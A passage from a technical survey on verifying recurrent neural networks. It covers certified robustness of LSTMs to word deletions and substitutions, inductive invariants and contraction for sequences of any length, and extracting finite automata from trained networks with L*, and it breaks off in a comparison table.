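ARC groups the hidden states by how many times each edit rule has been applied and how many words of the original sentence the network has passed. For example, the sentence "to the movie" might allow at most one deletion (of "to" or "the") and at most one substitution (of "film" or "movies" for "movie"). The table lists the edited beginnings of this sentence in each group.

| Original words passed | No edits | One deletion | One substitution | One of each |
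|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | to | (empty) | – | – |
| 2 | to the | the; to | – | – |
| 3 | to the movie | the movie; to movie | to the film; to the movies | the film; the movies; to film; to movies |

The nine possible sentences fall into four final groups, and ARC keeps one box of hidden states for each group. Two paths lead to the group with one deletion and two words passed. Either the rule deletes "to" and the network reads "the", or the network reads "to" and the rule deletes "the". ARC takes the smallest box that contains both hidden states. From this box, one step that reads "movie" covers both "the movie" and "to movie", and another that reads a box around "film" and "movies" covers all four sentences in the last group.

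In general, let $H_{k,j}$ be the box for the group that has used the rules $k$ times, where $k$ is a list with one count per rule, and has passed $j$ words. Write $e_r$ for one use of rule $r$, $s_r$ for the number of words it replaces, $R_r$ for a box around its replacements at this position, and $\sqcup$ for the smallest box containing two others. Then

$$H_{k,j} = \mathrm{LSTM}(x_j, H_{k,j-1}) \;\sqcup\; \bigsqcup_r \mathrm{LSTM}(R_r, H_{k-e_r,\,j-s_r})$$

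where $r$ ranges over the rules that apply to the words ending at position $j$. A deletion leaves nothing to read, so its term is simply $H_{k-e_r,\,j-s_r}$.

Running the nine sentences separately takes 21 LSTM steps. Reusing hidden states for shared beginnings reduces this to 12, and ARC takes seven. A step on boxes takes about twice as long because it computes both a lower and an upper bound, so ARC saves no time on a sentence this short. But for the 12,321 variants of a 20-word sentence counted earlier, ARC takes 96 steps, while running each variant separately takes 246,420. With fixed rules and limits, the number of ARC steps grows in proportion to the length of the sentence.

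Joining boxes loses precision. The smallest interval containing $[1, 2]$ and $[10, 12]$ is $[1, 12]$, which includes values that no edited sentence produces. ARC also joins the final groups into one box before it bounds the scores. Bounding each group's scores separately would never give looser bounds and would take little extra time. ARC could also use tighter shapes than boxes, such as the zonotopes in RNN-Guard.

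Xu, Shi and colleagues had already grouped states by the number of edits used, but only for substitutions, in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (2020). The groups work like the states of a small automaton that generates the edited sentences.

### Training on the bound

Boxes prove almost nothing about an LSTM trained in the ordinary way, so these methods also change the training. Ordinary training lowers a loss that is large when the margin is small. For two classes and a margin $m$, the usual loss is

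$$L(m) = \ln(1 + e^{-m})$$

Certified training also applies this loss to $\underline{m}$, the lower bound on the margin that the verifier proves for all permitted edits. If a sentence has a margin of 2 but the proven bound is −1, the ordinary loss is 0.13 and the loss on the bound is 1.31. Jia and colleagues minimise a weighted average,

$$(1 - \kappa)\,L(m) + \kappa\,L(\underline{m})$$

Every operation on the boxes has a gradient, so gradient descent can adjust the weights to raise $\underline{m}$. The program starts with boxes shrunk to the original words and enlarges them gradually. Using full-size boxes from the start lowered the convolutional network's certified share by five percentage points.

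Jia and colleagues tested this on 1,000 IMDB reviews, allowing any number of substitutions. They count a review as certified only if the network also classifies it correctly. With ordinary training, an LSTM that reads the review in both directions had no certified reviews, and an attack left only 6.9% correctly classified. With certified training, 63.0% of reviews were certified and 64.7% were correctly classified under attack, so the share that are correct under every substitution lies between these two figures. Adding randomly edited reviews to the ordinary training data raised accuracy under attack to 33.0%, but still no reviews were certified.

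Certified training lowers accuracy on unedited text. In *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, Bouri and Saoud (2025) report that it reduced the accuracy of a bidirectional LSTM from 89.1% to 77.6% on IMDB, and from 74.7% to 54.3% on Yahoo! Answers questions covering ten topics. Jia and colleagues found that their certified networks fit even the training data poorly. Their certified convolutional network correctly classified 86% of its training reviews, while the ordinary one correctly classified 89% of test reviews. Certified training also took two to four times as long per pass over the data.

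Networks lose less accuracy when they have to withstand fewer edits. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison on IMDB, networks trained with ARC for one and two substitutions had accuracies of 87.7% and 86.3%, while a network trained with Jia and colleagues' method for any number of substitutions had an accuracy of 76.8%. When ARC checked up to two substitutions, it certified 71.0% of reviews for an ARC-trained network and 64.8% for the network trained with Jia and colleagues' method.

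### More robust, or easier to bound

A higher certified share can mean that the network is robust to more edits or only that the boxes have become tighter. When few edits are permitted, a program can check which by running the network on every variant. Zhang and colleagues did this for LSTMs with 100-dimensional hidden states on SST2, a set of short film-review sentences. The table gives percentages of all test sentences, and the last column is the exact share that the network classifies correctly under every permitted edit.

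| Permitted edits | Training | Ordinary accuracy | Certified | Correct on every variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 deletions, 2 substitutions | Ordinary | 84.6 | 4.6 | 68.9 |
| | ARC | 82.5 | 72.5 | 77.0 |
| 2 duplications, 2 substitutions | Ordinary | 84.6 | 0.5 | 55.1 |
| | ARC | 80.2 | 55.4 | 64.0 |
| 2 deletions, 2 duplications | Ordinary | 84.6 | 1.2 | 65.2 |
| | ARC | 82.6 | 69.4 | 74.6 |
| Review phrases, 2 substitutions | Ordinary | 83.9 | 21.0 | 71.0 |
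| | ARC | 82.3 | 74.2 | 77.1 |

The deletions remove common words such as "the" and "of". The phrase rules include changing "this movie" to "the film" and repeating an exclamation mark.

In the first pair of rows, training with ARC raised the certified share by 67.9 points, but the share that was actually robust rose by only 8.1. Most of the gain in this and the other pairs came from tighter bounds. The results of Jia and colleagues are different because they allowed any number of substitutions. Their ordinary LSTM was robust on at most 6.9% of reviews and the certified one on at least 63.0%, so actual robustness rose by at least 56 points. An ordinary network already withstands most combinations of a few edits, which leaves less room to improve.

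One network can be more robust than another yet have fewer inputs certified as robust. A network trained with ASCC, which uses attacks instead of proven bounds, was correct on every variant with up to two substitutions for 80.8% of IMDB reviews, compared with 78.2% for a network trained with ARC. But ARC could not certify any of the reviews for the ASCC network.

Tighter bounds help most on networks that were not trained with interval bounds. On 100 SST2 sentences with up to three substitutions each, POPQORN, which has the tighter bounds, certified 28% for an ordinary LSTM, compared with 5% for ARC, even though POPQORN had to cover a whole ball around each word's embedding. On the ARC-trained network, ARC certified 67% and POPQORN 22%, but POPQORN crashed on 45% of the sentences. POPQORN took 12.7 minutes per sentence, and ARC took 0.17 seconds.

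Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, found a similar pattern in feed-forward networks, where box bounds became tighter only when the networks were trained on boxes. Tight boxes may limit what a network can learn. For image classifiers, *CTBENCH* (2024) reports that when the permitted changes were small, the networks with the highest certified accuracy had the loosest boxes. Certifying such networks requires a more precise verifier than boxes.

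### Beyond the reach of enumeration

Zhang and colleagues also took the LSTM trained for two duplications and two substitutions and raised the limit on each kind of edit from one to five.

| Limit on each kind of edit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified | 63.7% | 55.4% | 49.5% | 45.0% | 41.7% |
| Correct on every variant | 67.3% | 64.0% | 61.9% | – | – |

Enumeration stopped after three edits because there were too many variants. With five edits, one sentence had about $10^{10}$ variants. ARC took an average of 3.6 minutes to check the whole test set. The gap between the two rows grows from 3.6 to 12.4 points, so the bounds get looser with more edits.

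Bouri and Saoud say that ARC is effective only up to two substitutions and that its performance drops sharply beyond that. But the decline in this test is gradual, even though the network was trained for at most two substitutions.

The symbols in ARC's rules need not be words, so a network that reads characters could have rules for typing errors, but Zhang and colleagues tested only word and phrase edits. Jia and colleagues note that typing errors give more variants per word than synonyms do, which would probably make the boxes larger. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (2025) certifies convolutional classifiers against character insertions, deletions and substitutions. It certified 38.80% of news articles against one edit and 13.93% against two.

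### Work since 2025

Newer training methods for LSTMs penalise sensitivity directly. Bouri and Saoud compute a matrix $M$ whose entry $M_{ij}$ bounds the absolute value of the derivative of output $i$ with respect to input coordinate $j$ at every input. A change $\delta$ then alters output $i$ by at most $\sum_j M_{ij}|\delta_j|$. Adding the entries of $M$ to the training loss makes the network less sensitive. Each training pass over IMDB took 25 seconds, compared with almost five minutes for training on boxes. The trained network classified 89.6% of unedited reviews correctly.

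Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, also bound the second derivatives, with a tensor $T$, and give the bound

$$\sum_j M_{ij}|\delta_j| + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{j,k} T_{ijk}|\delta_j||\delta_k|$$

They describe the result as tighter certified robustness. But the bound can never be tighter than the first sum alone, which is already valid because $M$ covers the derivatives at every input. The second sum would be useful if the first used the derivatives at the original sentence instead of their largest possible values. Penalising $T$ may still improve training.

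Both papers call their results certified, but the percentages they report are accuracies under particular attacks. These accuracies give an upper limit on the share of inputs that are robust, but they do not prove robustness. In the 2026 experiments, the program computes the second-derivative bounds only for the last step in each reading direction. A certificate for the whole sentence would have to follow each change through all the steps.

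The reported improvement is also doubtful. For Yahoo! Answers, Bouri and colleagues report 89.8% accuracy under one attack, compared with 68.6% for the 2025 method. But the 89.8% covers only questions that the network classified correctly before the attack. The network's ordinary accuracy was 66.4%, so the 89.8% corresponds to about 60% of all questions. The 68.6% comes from the 2025 paper, which describes a random sample of test questions and doesn't mention excluding those the network had misclassified before the attack. If the 68.6% covers all questions, Bouri and colleagues' method did worse.

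The main alternative for edits that change a text's length is smoothing by random deletion, as in *AdaptDel* (2025). This method deletes random words from many copies of the text, classifies each copy and takes the most common answer. The guarantee covers a limited number of insertions, deletions and substitutions. It applies to this vote, not to a single run of the network, and holds only with a stated confidence.

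## Proofs for sequences of any length

A verifier that bounds the hidden state step by step must do more computation for each extra frame, and its proof covers only one sequence length. If it uses an invariant instead, it checks a single step of the network and extends the result to every later step by induction.

### Sets that no input can leave

Let $f$ be the cell and $X$ the set of frames allowed at every step. A set $I$ of hidden states is an inductive invariant if

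$$h_0 \in I \qquad \text{and} \qquad f(h, x) \in I \quad \text{for every } h \in I,\ x \in X$$

The starting state is in $I$, so the next state is too, and so is every state after that. If the original class has the highest score everywhere in $I$, no allowed sequence of any length changes the predicted class.

Take a single neuron with $h_0 = 0$, frames between −1 and 1, and

$$h_t = \mathrm{ReLU}(0.5\,h_{t-1} + x_t)$$

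The interval $[0, 2]$ is an invariant, because a ReLU never outputs a negative number and $0.5 \cdot 2 + 1 = 2$. If class A has a constant score of 2.5 and class B has the score $h$, the network always outputs A. The interval $[0, 1.9]$ is not an invariant, because a frame with value 1 takes $h$ from 1.9 to 1.95.

If the recurrent weight is 1 instead of 0.5, no fixed bound exists, because $t$ frames of 1 bring the neuron to $t$. But $h_t \leq t$ holds at every step, and it becomes an invariant once the state includes the step number, because $h \leq t$ implies $h + x \leq t + 1$.

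Local robustness doesn't fit this definition well, because the ball of allowed frames is centred on a different recorded frame at each step, while $X$ stays the same. The definition does fit if the recorded sequence repeats one frame. For a real recording, $X$ would have to contain the balls around all its frames. The proof would then have to cover those frames in any order, but a useful classifier should often change its answer when the order changes.

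A network may also have an invariant of one shape but not of another. Suppose again that two neurons are always active and that the recurrent weights rotate the hidden state by 45 degrees and shrink it by 10%. No box is an invariant, because every box gets wider at each step. A regular octagon centred on the network's resting state is an invariant, because rotating it by 45 degrees maps it onto itself and the shrinking leaves room for small inputs.

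The square in this example satisfies a weaker condition, recurrence. Siegelmann, Paganini and Mallada (2026), in *Stability Analysis and Data-driven Verification via Recurrent Lyapunov Functions*, call a set recurrent if every path that starts in it returns within a finite time. Without new input, two steps turn the square by 90 degrees and shrink it by 19%, so every path that starts in the square is back inside it after two steps. Their method uses only data from sample runs to certify the stability of dynamical systems in general. To use it for robustness, a verifier would also have to check the states visited between returns.

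### Bounds that grow with the step number

Jacoby and colleagues search for invariants automatically. They take one copy of the network and turn the old hidden state into an ordinary input. The step number $t$ becomes another input, so the network grows by one neuron however long the sequence is. For each recurrent neuron, the program looks for two slopes such that

$$\alpha_l\,(t-1) \;\leq\; h_{t-1} \;\leq\; \alpha_u\,(t-1)$$

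A verifier for feed-forward networks then assumes these bounds hold at step $t$ and checks whether any new value can break the bounds for the next step. If none can, the bounds are an invariant. The verifier also checks the states within the bounds, and the property holds if none of them can violate it.

In their example, a ReLU neuron adds up frames between −3 and 3, and the question is whether it can reach 16 within five steps. If $h_{t-1} \leq 3(t-1)$, then $h_t$ is at most $3(t-1) + 3 = 3t$, which confirms the invariant. After five steps the bound is 15, so the neuron cannot reach 16.

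With one recurrent neuron, the program finds the slope $\alpha_u$ by binary search. It raises $\alpha_u$ if the bound is not an invariant, and lowers it if the bound is an invariant but too loose to prove the property. With several neurons in a layer, changing one slope can break the bound on another. Suppose a neuron adds a second neuron's value to its own and subtracts a frame between −3 and 3. If the second neuron's slope is 0, a slope of 8 works for the first, because $8(t-1) + 3 \leq 8t$. If the second slope has to rise to 2, the sum can reach $10t - 7$, which exceeds $8t$ from the fourth step on. (Jacoby and colleagues mistakenly say that the bound fails within three steps.) The program therefore chooses all the slopes of a layer together by solving a mixed-integer program.

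That program includes a condition for every step up to a chosen maximum, so the resulting proofs cover sequences up to this length, not of every length. For some networks the limit is unavoidable. If a neuron has a recurrent weight of 1.1 and frames of at most 1, the slope must satisfy

$$1.1\,\alpha_u(t-1) + 1 \leq \alpha_u t, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad t \leq 11 - \frac{10}{\alpha_u}$$

No slope works for 11 steps or more. For 10 steps, the slope must be at least 10, which gives a bound of 100, although the neuron's value cannot exceed 15.9.

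The bounds also have no constant term, so they cannot express the invariant $[0, 2]$ from the first example. In that example, the neuron can reach 1 after one frame, so the slope must be at least 1. After 20 frames the bound is therefore at least 20, while the true value is below 2. Jacoby and colleagues say their program proved less on longer sequences because of this kind of looseness.

They tested speaker-recognition networks with about 220 neurons, of which only two to eight were recurrent. The inputs were 25 constant sequences, with a radius of 0.01. Tran and colleagues later reused both the sequences and the radius. The table gives the number of proofs out of 25.

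| Recurrent neurons | 2 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps | Average time at 20 steps (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 8.6 |
| 2 + 2 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 15.2 |
| 4 | 25 | 25 | 14 | 12 | 264.4 |
| 4 + 2 | 25 | 19 | 16 | 15 | 24.3 |
| 4 + 4 | 25 | 25 | 8 | 8 | 8.2 |
| 8 | 25 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 71.3 |

For lengths from 2 to 20, the program proved 1,919 of 2,850 cases and found no adequate invariant for the other 931. The median time was 5.4 seconds and the longest was 95 minutes. The number of proofs fell most sharply for the network with eight neurons in one layer.

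On a smaller network, the program finished a query with 180 steps in 2.5 seconds, while the unrolling method of Akintunde and colleagues had no answer after 24 hours. Tran and colleagues later found failing sequences for this same network, so the speed means little until someone resolves the contradiction. One possible cause is that Jacoby and colleagues checked only whether the class with the second-highest score could overtake the first, although another class could still do so. But this would hardly explain the proofs the program also gave at a radius of 1.

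Tran and colleagues also ran the program on the larger networks. With eight recurrent neurons and 20 steps, it proved 2 of 25 cases in 14 seconds on average, while their inexact star sets proved 17 in 11 seconds. With two layers of four neurons, the program was about 200 times as fast as the star sets but proved only 8 cases, while the star sets proved 21.

### Enlarging a polytope until it stops growing

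The 2020 study of cognitive tasks by Zhang and colleagues builds invariants from polytopes, which can express relations between neurons. Its networks imitate an experiment in which a person watches moving dots and decides whether they drift left or right. A network with seven state neurons runs for 110 steps. It receives no stimulus for the first 10 steps, then one number per step as noisy evidence for 50 steps, and has to respond during the last 50. Its output counts as a choice only if it stays above 0.5 or below −0.5 at the end.

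The program computes exactly where one step takes a polytope, splitting the polytope at undecided ReLUs. If the result lies inside the original polytope, that polytope is an invariant. If not, the program enlarges the polytope to include the result and tries again. If the polytope reaches an unsafe state, the program ends the search, moves one step forward, and starts a new search from there.

This search may never end. For the neuron with a recurrent weight of 0.5, it starts at 0 and produces the intervals $[0, 1]$, $[0, 1.5]$, $[0, 1.75]$ and so on, which approach $[0, 2]$ but never reach it. Abstract interpretation can force the search to stop with an operation called widening. A simple version drops any bound that keeps moving, which here leaves $[0, \infty)$, with no upper bound. Zhang and colleagues considered standard widening too imprecise, so they instead pushed each face of the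 polytope outward just far enough to include the new states. With several neurons, this can add enough room to contain the next result.

The allowed inputs change when the response phase begins, so each phase needs its own invariant. Zhang and colleagues first checked whether the network always chooses correctly when all the evidence lies in a given range on one side of zero. They tried 30 ranges, with a limit of 100 minutes each, and compared their program with NNV, the star-set software that Tran and colleagues later extended. The table counts the ranges that each method settled, either by proving that the network always chooses correctly or by showing that it doesn't.

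| Evidence | Ranges | Polytopes only | Polytopes with invariants | Exact star sets | Star sets with boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 19 | 19 | 19 | 16 | 19 |
| Hard, positive | 8 | 4 | 8 | 0 | 3 |
| Hard, negative | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Invariants helped where the number of polytopes exploded, because the program could stop following a polytope once a safe invariant enclosed it. They did not help with negative evidence, where single polytopes became too complicated, reaching about 100,000 faces within 15 steps.

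Zhang and colleagues also checked whether one strong piece of opposing evidence could reverse the choice, which is similar to checking robustness to a change in one frame. The program with invariants settled 23 of 48 ranges, and exact star sets settled 29. They also report that each method settled four ranges that the other did not, but this can't be right, because the two totals would then be equal.

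These proofs depend on rounded arithmetic, and Zhang and colleagues assume that the rounding errors are too small to matter. Spacer, a model checker that uses exact arithmetic, could handle variants of the first question but took more than 20 hours.

### Temporal formulas as fixed points

An invariant proves that something always holds. Aoshima and Usui, in *Model checking RNNs with modal µ-calculus*, a 2020 poster, propose a method for a much wider range of temporal properties. In the modal μ-calculus, $\Box x$ means that every possible next state is in the set $x$. "Always $\psi$" and "eventually $\psi$" are then

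$$\nu x.\,(\psi \wedge \Box x) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mu x.\,(\psi \vee \Box x)$$

The symbol $\nu$ denotes the largest set that satisfies $x = \psi \wedge \Box x$, and $\mu$ denotes the smallest set that satisfies $x = \psi \vee \Box x$. The first formula therefore describes the largest set of states within $\psi$ that the network cannot leave, whatever input it receives.

An algorithm can find this set by starting with all states in $\psi$ and repeatedly removing those from which some input leads outside the remaining set. Take the neuron with a recurrent weight of 0.5 and let $\psi$ be $h \leq 1.9$. A state stays within this limit on every input only if $0.5h + 1 \leq 1.9$, so the first round leaves $h \leq 1.8$. The next three rounds leave $h \leq 1.6$, $h \leq 1.2$ and $h \leq 0.4$, and the fifth leaves nothing. The property fails because the starting state has been removed, and five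 frames of 1 bring the neuron to 1.94, which is above the limit. For $h \leq 2.5$, the first round removes nothing, which proves the property.

In Aoshima and Usui's example, a network controls a nuclear plant and must lower a control rod at some point after any high temperature. They represent sets of states by constrained zonotopes, which are hybrid zonotopes without switches. A ReLU can turn a convex set into a non-convex one, so their claim that the result of any layer is again a constrained zonotope cannot be exactly true. A program would have to enclose the result in a constrained zonotope. The poster reports no implementation or measurements. Aoshima and Usui acknowledge that the search may never stop and that their constrained zonotopes do not cover the products in gated cells.

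Later work on agents includes experiments. *Bounded and Unbounded Verification of RNN-Based Agents in Non-deterministic Environments* (Hosseini and Lomuscio, 2023) presented a sound algorithm for properties without a time limit. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) extended the approach to every formula of linear temporal logic and to state-space models. In tests on standard reinforcement-learning tasks, Hosseini and colleagues verified some properties without a time limit, and their program was about ten times as fast as earlier ones on properties with a time limit. Because reachability over unlimited time is undecidable, no sound method of this kind can answer every query.

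### Cells that shrink differences

A different argument works for any recorded sequence, because it follows the distance between the original run and the altered one. Suppose that for all hidden states and frames

$$\|f(h, x) - f(h', x')\| \;\leq\; L\,\|h - h'\| + K\,\|x - x'\|$$

with $L < 1$. Such a cell is contracting. Both runs start from the same state, and each frame differs by at most $\varepsilon$, so the distance $d_t$ between the hidden states satisfies $d_t \leq L\,d_{t-1} + K\varepsilon$ with $d_0 = 0$. Applying this repeatedly gives

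$$d_t \;\leq\; K\varepsilon\,(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{t-1}) \;\leq\; \frac{K\varepsilon}{1 - L}$$

The last bound is an invariant for the pair of runs, since $L \cdot K\varepsilon/(1-L) + K\varepsilon = K\varepsilon/(1-L)$. The difference between the scores of classes $j$ and $i$ then changes by at most $\|w_j - w_i\|\,K\varepsilon/(1-L)$, where $w_i$ is row $i$ of $W_y$. If the original margin over every other class is larger than this bound, the input is robust.

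For a plain cell with ReLU or tanh, $L$ can be the largest factor by which $W_h$ stretches a vector, and $K$ can be the largest factor by which $W_x$ does. The neuron with a recurrent weight of 0.5 has $L = 0.5$ and $K = 1$, so changes of 0.1 in every frame never change its value by more than 0.2.

This test can fail even though differences eventually die out. The matrix

$$W_h = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 2 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

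can more than double the length of a vector in one step, but if the neurons stay active, ten steps shrink every vector to about 4% of its length or less. The definition in *R2DN* (2025) allows for this. It requires differences between starting states to shrink exponentially but permits a constant factor, the overshoot, by which they may grow at first.

### The cost in memory

The same inequality limits how much earlier frames can affect the last hidden state of a contracting network. A change of size $\varepsilon$ in a frame $k$ steps before the end moves that state by at most $K L^k \varepsilon$.

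| $L$ | Bound on the total effect, $1/(1-L)$ | Share of a change left after 100 steps, $L^{100}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | $8 \times 10^{-31}$ |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.00003 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.37 |

Raising $L$ from 0.9 to 0.99 lets the network remember 100 steps back, but divides the certified radius by ten if nothing else changes.

Some tasks rule out contraction. To check whether a string has an even number of 0s, a network must give different answers to two strings of any length that differ only in their first symbol. In a contracting network, the two final hidden states get closer as the strings get longer, so at least one of the margins shrinks towards 0. An LSTM that counts with a forget gate of 1 isn't contracting, because a difference in its count doesn't shrink over time.

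Ordinary training does not ensure contraction, so Hamelbeck and Schiffer had to enforce it for their water-tank networks. They also cite published stability conditions for GRUs, LSTMs and echo state networks (whose recurrent weights stay at random values). *R2DN* instead proposes a network design in which every choice of parameters gives a contracting model.

A network may also be contracting only within an invariant, which limits its memory less than contracting everywhere. Consider $h_t = \tanh(2h_{t-1} + x_t)$ with frames between −0.1 and 0.1. Near 0, this update nearly doubles differences between hidden states. But $[0.9, 1]$ is an invariant, because the pre-activation is at least $2 \cdot 0.9 - 0.1 = 1.7$ and $\tanh(1.7)$ is about 0.935. The slope of tanh at these pre-activations is at most 0.125, which gives $L = 0.25$ and $K = 0.125$, so changes of $\varepsilon$ in every frame move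 the hidden state by at most $\varepsilon/6$. By symmetry, the same holds on $[-1, -0.9]$. The neuron can therefore store one bit, its sign, for any number of steps and still be provably robust, as long as no frame is large enough to flip it.

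## Finite automata learned from trained networks

The neuron at the end of the previous section, $h_t = \tanh(2h_{t-1} + x_t)$, can store one bit because small frames never move its value out of $[0.9, 1]$ or $[-1, -0.9]$. Suppose it starts at 0.95, reads only the frames −4, 0 and 4, and accepts a sequence if its final value is positive. A frame of 4 puts the value in the upper interval, a frame of −4 puts it in the lower one, and a frame of 0 keeps it in its current interval. A DFA with two states and three letters therefore accepts exactly the same sequences as this network, whatever their length, and a classical model checker can analyse the DFA instead.

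For a trained network, nobody knows such intervals in advance, and there may be no small DFA that matches it exactly. The methods in this section learn a DFA from the network's outputs and sometimes also its hidden states. They need a finite alphabet, such as characters, words or event codes, and treat the network as a binary classifier. If there are more than two classes, they can compare one class with all the others.

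### Angluin's algorithm L*

L*, which Angluin published in 1987, builds a DFA from the answers to two kinds of query. A membership query asks whether the network accepts a particular string, and running the network on that string gives the answer. An equivalence query asks whether a proposed DFA accepts exactly the same strings as the network. If not, the answer must include a string that only one of them accepts.

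*On-the-fly Black-Box Probably Approximately Correct Checking of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Mayr, Visca and Yovine, 2020) gives a small example in which the correct strings are "ab" repeated zero or more times. The table starts with the empty string, which the network accepts, and the strings "a" and "b", which it rejects. The algorithm then extends "a" and finds that the network rejects "aa" and accepts "ab". It proposes a DFA with two states, one for strings that behave like the empty string and one for strings that behave like "a". This DFA treats "b" like "a", so it wrongly accepts "bb". Given "bb" as a counterexample, the algorithm adds a column that records whether the network accepts each string followed by "b", and this column separates "a" from "b".

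| String | Accepted | Accepted after one more "b" | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | yes | no | 1 |
| a | no | yes | 2 |
| b | no | no | 3 |
| aa | no | no | 3 |
| ab | yes | no | 1 |
| ba | no | no | 3 |
| bb | no | no | 3 |

Making each distinct pair of answers a state gives a correct DFA. Reading "a" in state 1 leads to state 2, and reading "b" in state 2 leads back to state 1. All other transitions lead to state 3, which no string can leave.

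If some DFA matches the network exactly, L* returns the smallest such DFA in a number of steps polynomial in its number of states and the length of the longest counterexample. A network with 32-bit numbers always has a matching DFA, but that DFA may have far too many states to learn, so implementations limit the running time or the number of states.

The table needs a row for each pair of state and letter. With 26 states, ten columns and an alphabet of 10,000 words, filling it takes about 2.6 million runs of the network. A question about one sentence can use a smaller alphabet. If each of the sentence's 20 words has eight substitutes, that alphabet has at most 180 words.

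Equivalence queries are harder, because no program can compare the network and the DFA on infinitely many strings.

### Comparing the DFA with the hidden states

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, answer equivalence queries using a second, cruder automaton. Its states are regions of the space of hidden states, and at the start there is only one region. The program explores this automaton and the proposed DFA together, letter by letter, and records which DFA state goes with each region.

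If the network and the proposed DFA classify a visited string differently, that string is a counterexample. The program may also find two strings that end in the same region but in different states of the DFA. Since L* always proposes a minimal DFA, some ending makes the DFA accept one of these strings and reject the other. The program adds this ending to both strings and runs the network on them. If the network classifies either extended string differently from the DFA, that string is a counterexample. If its classifications match the DFA's on both, the hidden states reached by the two original strings behave differently and should not share a region, so the program splits the region between them.

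Most splits add one region, but the first cuts the space along the ten coordinates in which the hidden states differ most, which can create 1,024 regions. This larger first split makes the program less likely to return a tiny, wrong DFA.

Every counterexample is genuine, because the program has run the network on it. But if the search finds no conflict, the two automata agree with each other and may both differ from the network, as Weiss and colleagues acknowledge. In one test, their program returned a two-state DFA for an LSTM trained on a five-state language. The three DFAs in that group agreed with their networks on an average of 93.5% of strings of length 1,000, so this one probably agreed on only about 80%.

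For the neuron at the start of this section, the regions do give a proof, because each frame maps all the hidden states in one interval into a single interval. Weiss and colleagues' program checks this only for the hidden states it visits.

### How large the automata become

Weiss and colleagues trained two-layer networks on random languages and stopped each extraction after 30 seconds. Each row of the table covers three GRUs and three LSTMs.

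| Letters | States in the correct DFA | Hidden units | States found, GRUs | States found, LSTMs | Runs out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 50 | 5, 5, 6 | 5, 5, 6 | 0 of 6 |
| 3 | 5 | 100 | 5, 5, 5 | 5, 5, 2 | 0 of 6 |
| 3 | 5 | 500 | 5, 5, 5 | 5, 5, 5 | 0 of 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 50 | 150, 93, 5 | 68, 59, 115 | 5 of 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 100 | 5, 5, 16 | 57, 5, 38 | 3 of 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 500 | 5, 5, 5 | 5, 5, 5 | 2 of 6 |
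| 3 | 10 | 50 | 11, 11, 155 | 10, 10, 10 | 5 of 6 |
| 3 | 10 | 100 | 11, 10, 11 | 10, 10, 11 | 1 of 6 |
| 3 | 10 | 500 | 10, 10, 10 | 10, 9, 10 | 6 of 6 |

Extraction became much harder when the alphabet grew from three letters to five, even though the correct DFAs still had five states. The largest DFAs came from the smallest networks, probably because these networks had learned their languages less cleanly, since each extra state reflects a difference in the network's outputs. Weiss and colleagues say the size of the hidden state does not affect their method, but larger networks take longer to run. For three letters and five states, the average extraction time rose from 1.7 to 7.0 seconds for GRUs and from 2.9 to 11.8 seconds for LSTMs as the hidden size went from 50 to 500.

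They count 36 of the 54 extractions as reaching equivalence with the correct DFA. Exactly 36 of the DFAs have the right number of states, but ten of those come from runs that hit the time limit.

An older method by Omlin and Giles first divides the range of each hidden-state coordinate into equal intervals. Even with two intervals per coordinate, 50 coordinates give $2^{50}$ regions. On the networks trained by Weiss and colleagues, the method often produced over 60,000 states in 1,000 seconds without finishing.

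No DFA can recognise balanced parentheses at every depth. For a GRU and an LSTM trained on this language, L* produced DFAs that were correct up to some depth, and each counterexample raised that depth by one. The depth reached 8 in 400 seconds. With random strings instead of the regions, it reached only 2 for the GRU and 3 for the LSTM. The search also found an unbalanced string that the GRU accepts, although the GRU had classified all of its roughly 44,700 training strings correctly.

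An LSTM trained to recognise simple email addresses made no errors on 40,000 training strings or 2,000 test strings, yet within seconds the program found that the network wrongly accepts "25.net". The extraction failed for this network, and the last DFA it proposed had 134 states and was little better than chance on the training strings.

### Checking a property during learning

A DFA too rough to describe a network can still reveal a mistake in it. Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues therefore checked the property while L* was still learning the DFA, in *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020). They applied the method to robustness in *Property-Directed Verification and Robustness Certification of Recurrent Neural Networks* and compared ways of drawing random strings in *Analysis of recurrent neural networks via property-directed verification of surrogate models*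 (2022).

The user states the property as a DFA that accepts exactly the strings the network is allowed to accept. Whenever L* proposes a DFA, a model checker runs it in parallel with the property's DFA and searches for a string that the proposed DFA accepts and the property's DFA rejects. If the two DFAs have 26 and 30 states, there are at most 780 pairs of states to search.

If the model checker finds such a string, the program runs the network on it. If the network accepts the string, the program reports a violation. If the network rejects it, the proposed DFA was wrong, and L* uses the string to improve the DFA.

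If the model checker finds no violation, the program draws random strings and looks for one that the network accepts and the proposed DFA rejects. If it finds one, it gives the string to L* and continues. If it finds none, it reports that the property holds. It does not look for strings that the DFA accepts and the network rejects, because they cannot violate the property.

In the earlier example, suppose the property forbids two b's in a row. The two-state DFA accepts "bb", so the model checker finds that string. The network rejects it, so "bb" becomes the counterexample that leads to the three-state DFA, which satisfies the property. The random test follows.

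To compare methods, Khmelnitsky and colleagues generated 30 random DFAs with up to 30 states over five letters and trained an LSTM on each to over 95% training accuracy. They made 138 properties by turning some of the DFAs' rejecting states into accepting ones, so every violation is a classification error by the network. They limited each run to ten minutes.

| Method | Average time (s) | Violations found | Average length of violation | Average runs of the network | Average states in final DFA |
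|---|---|---|---|---|---|
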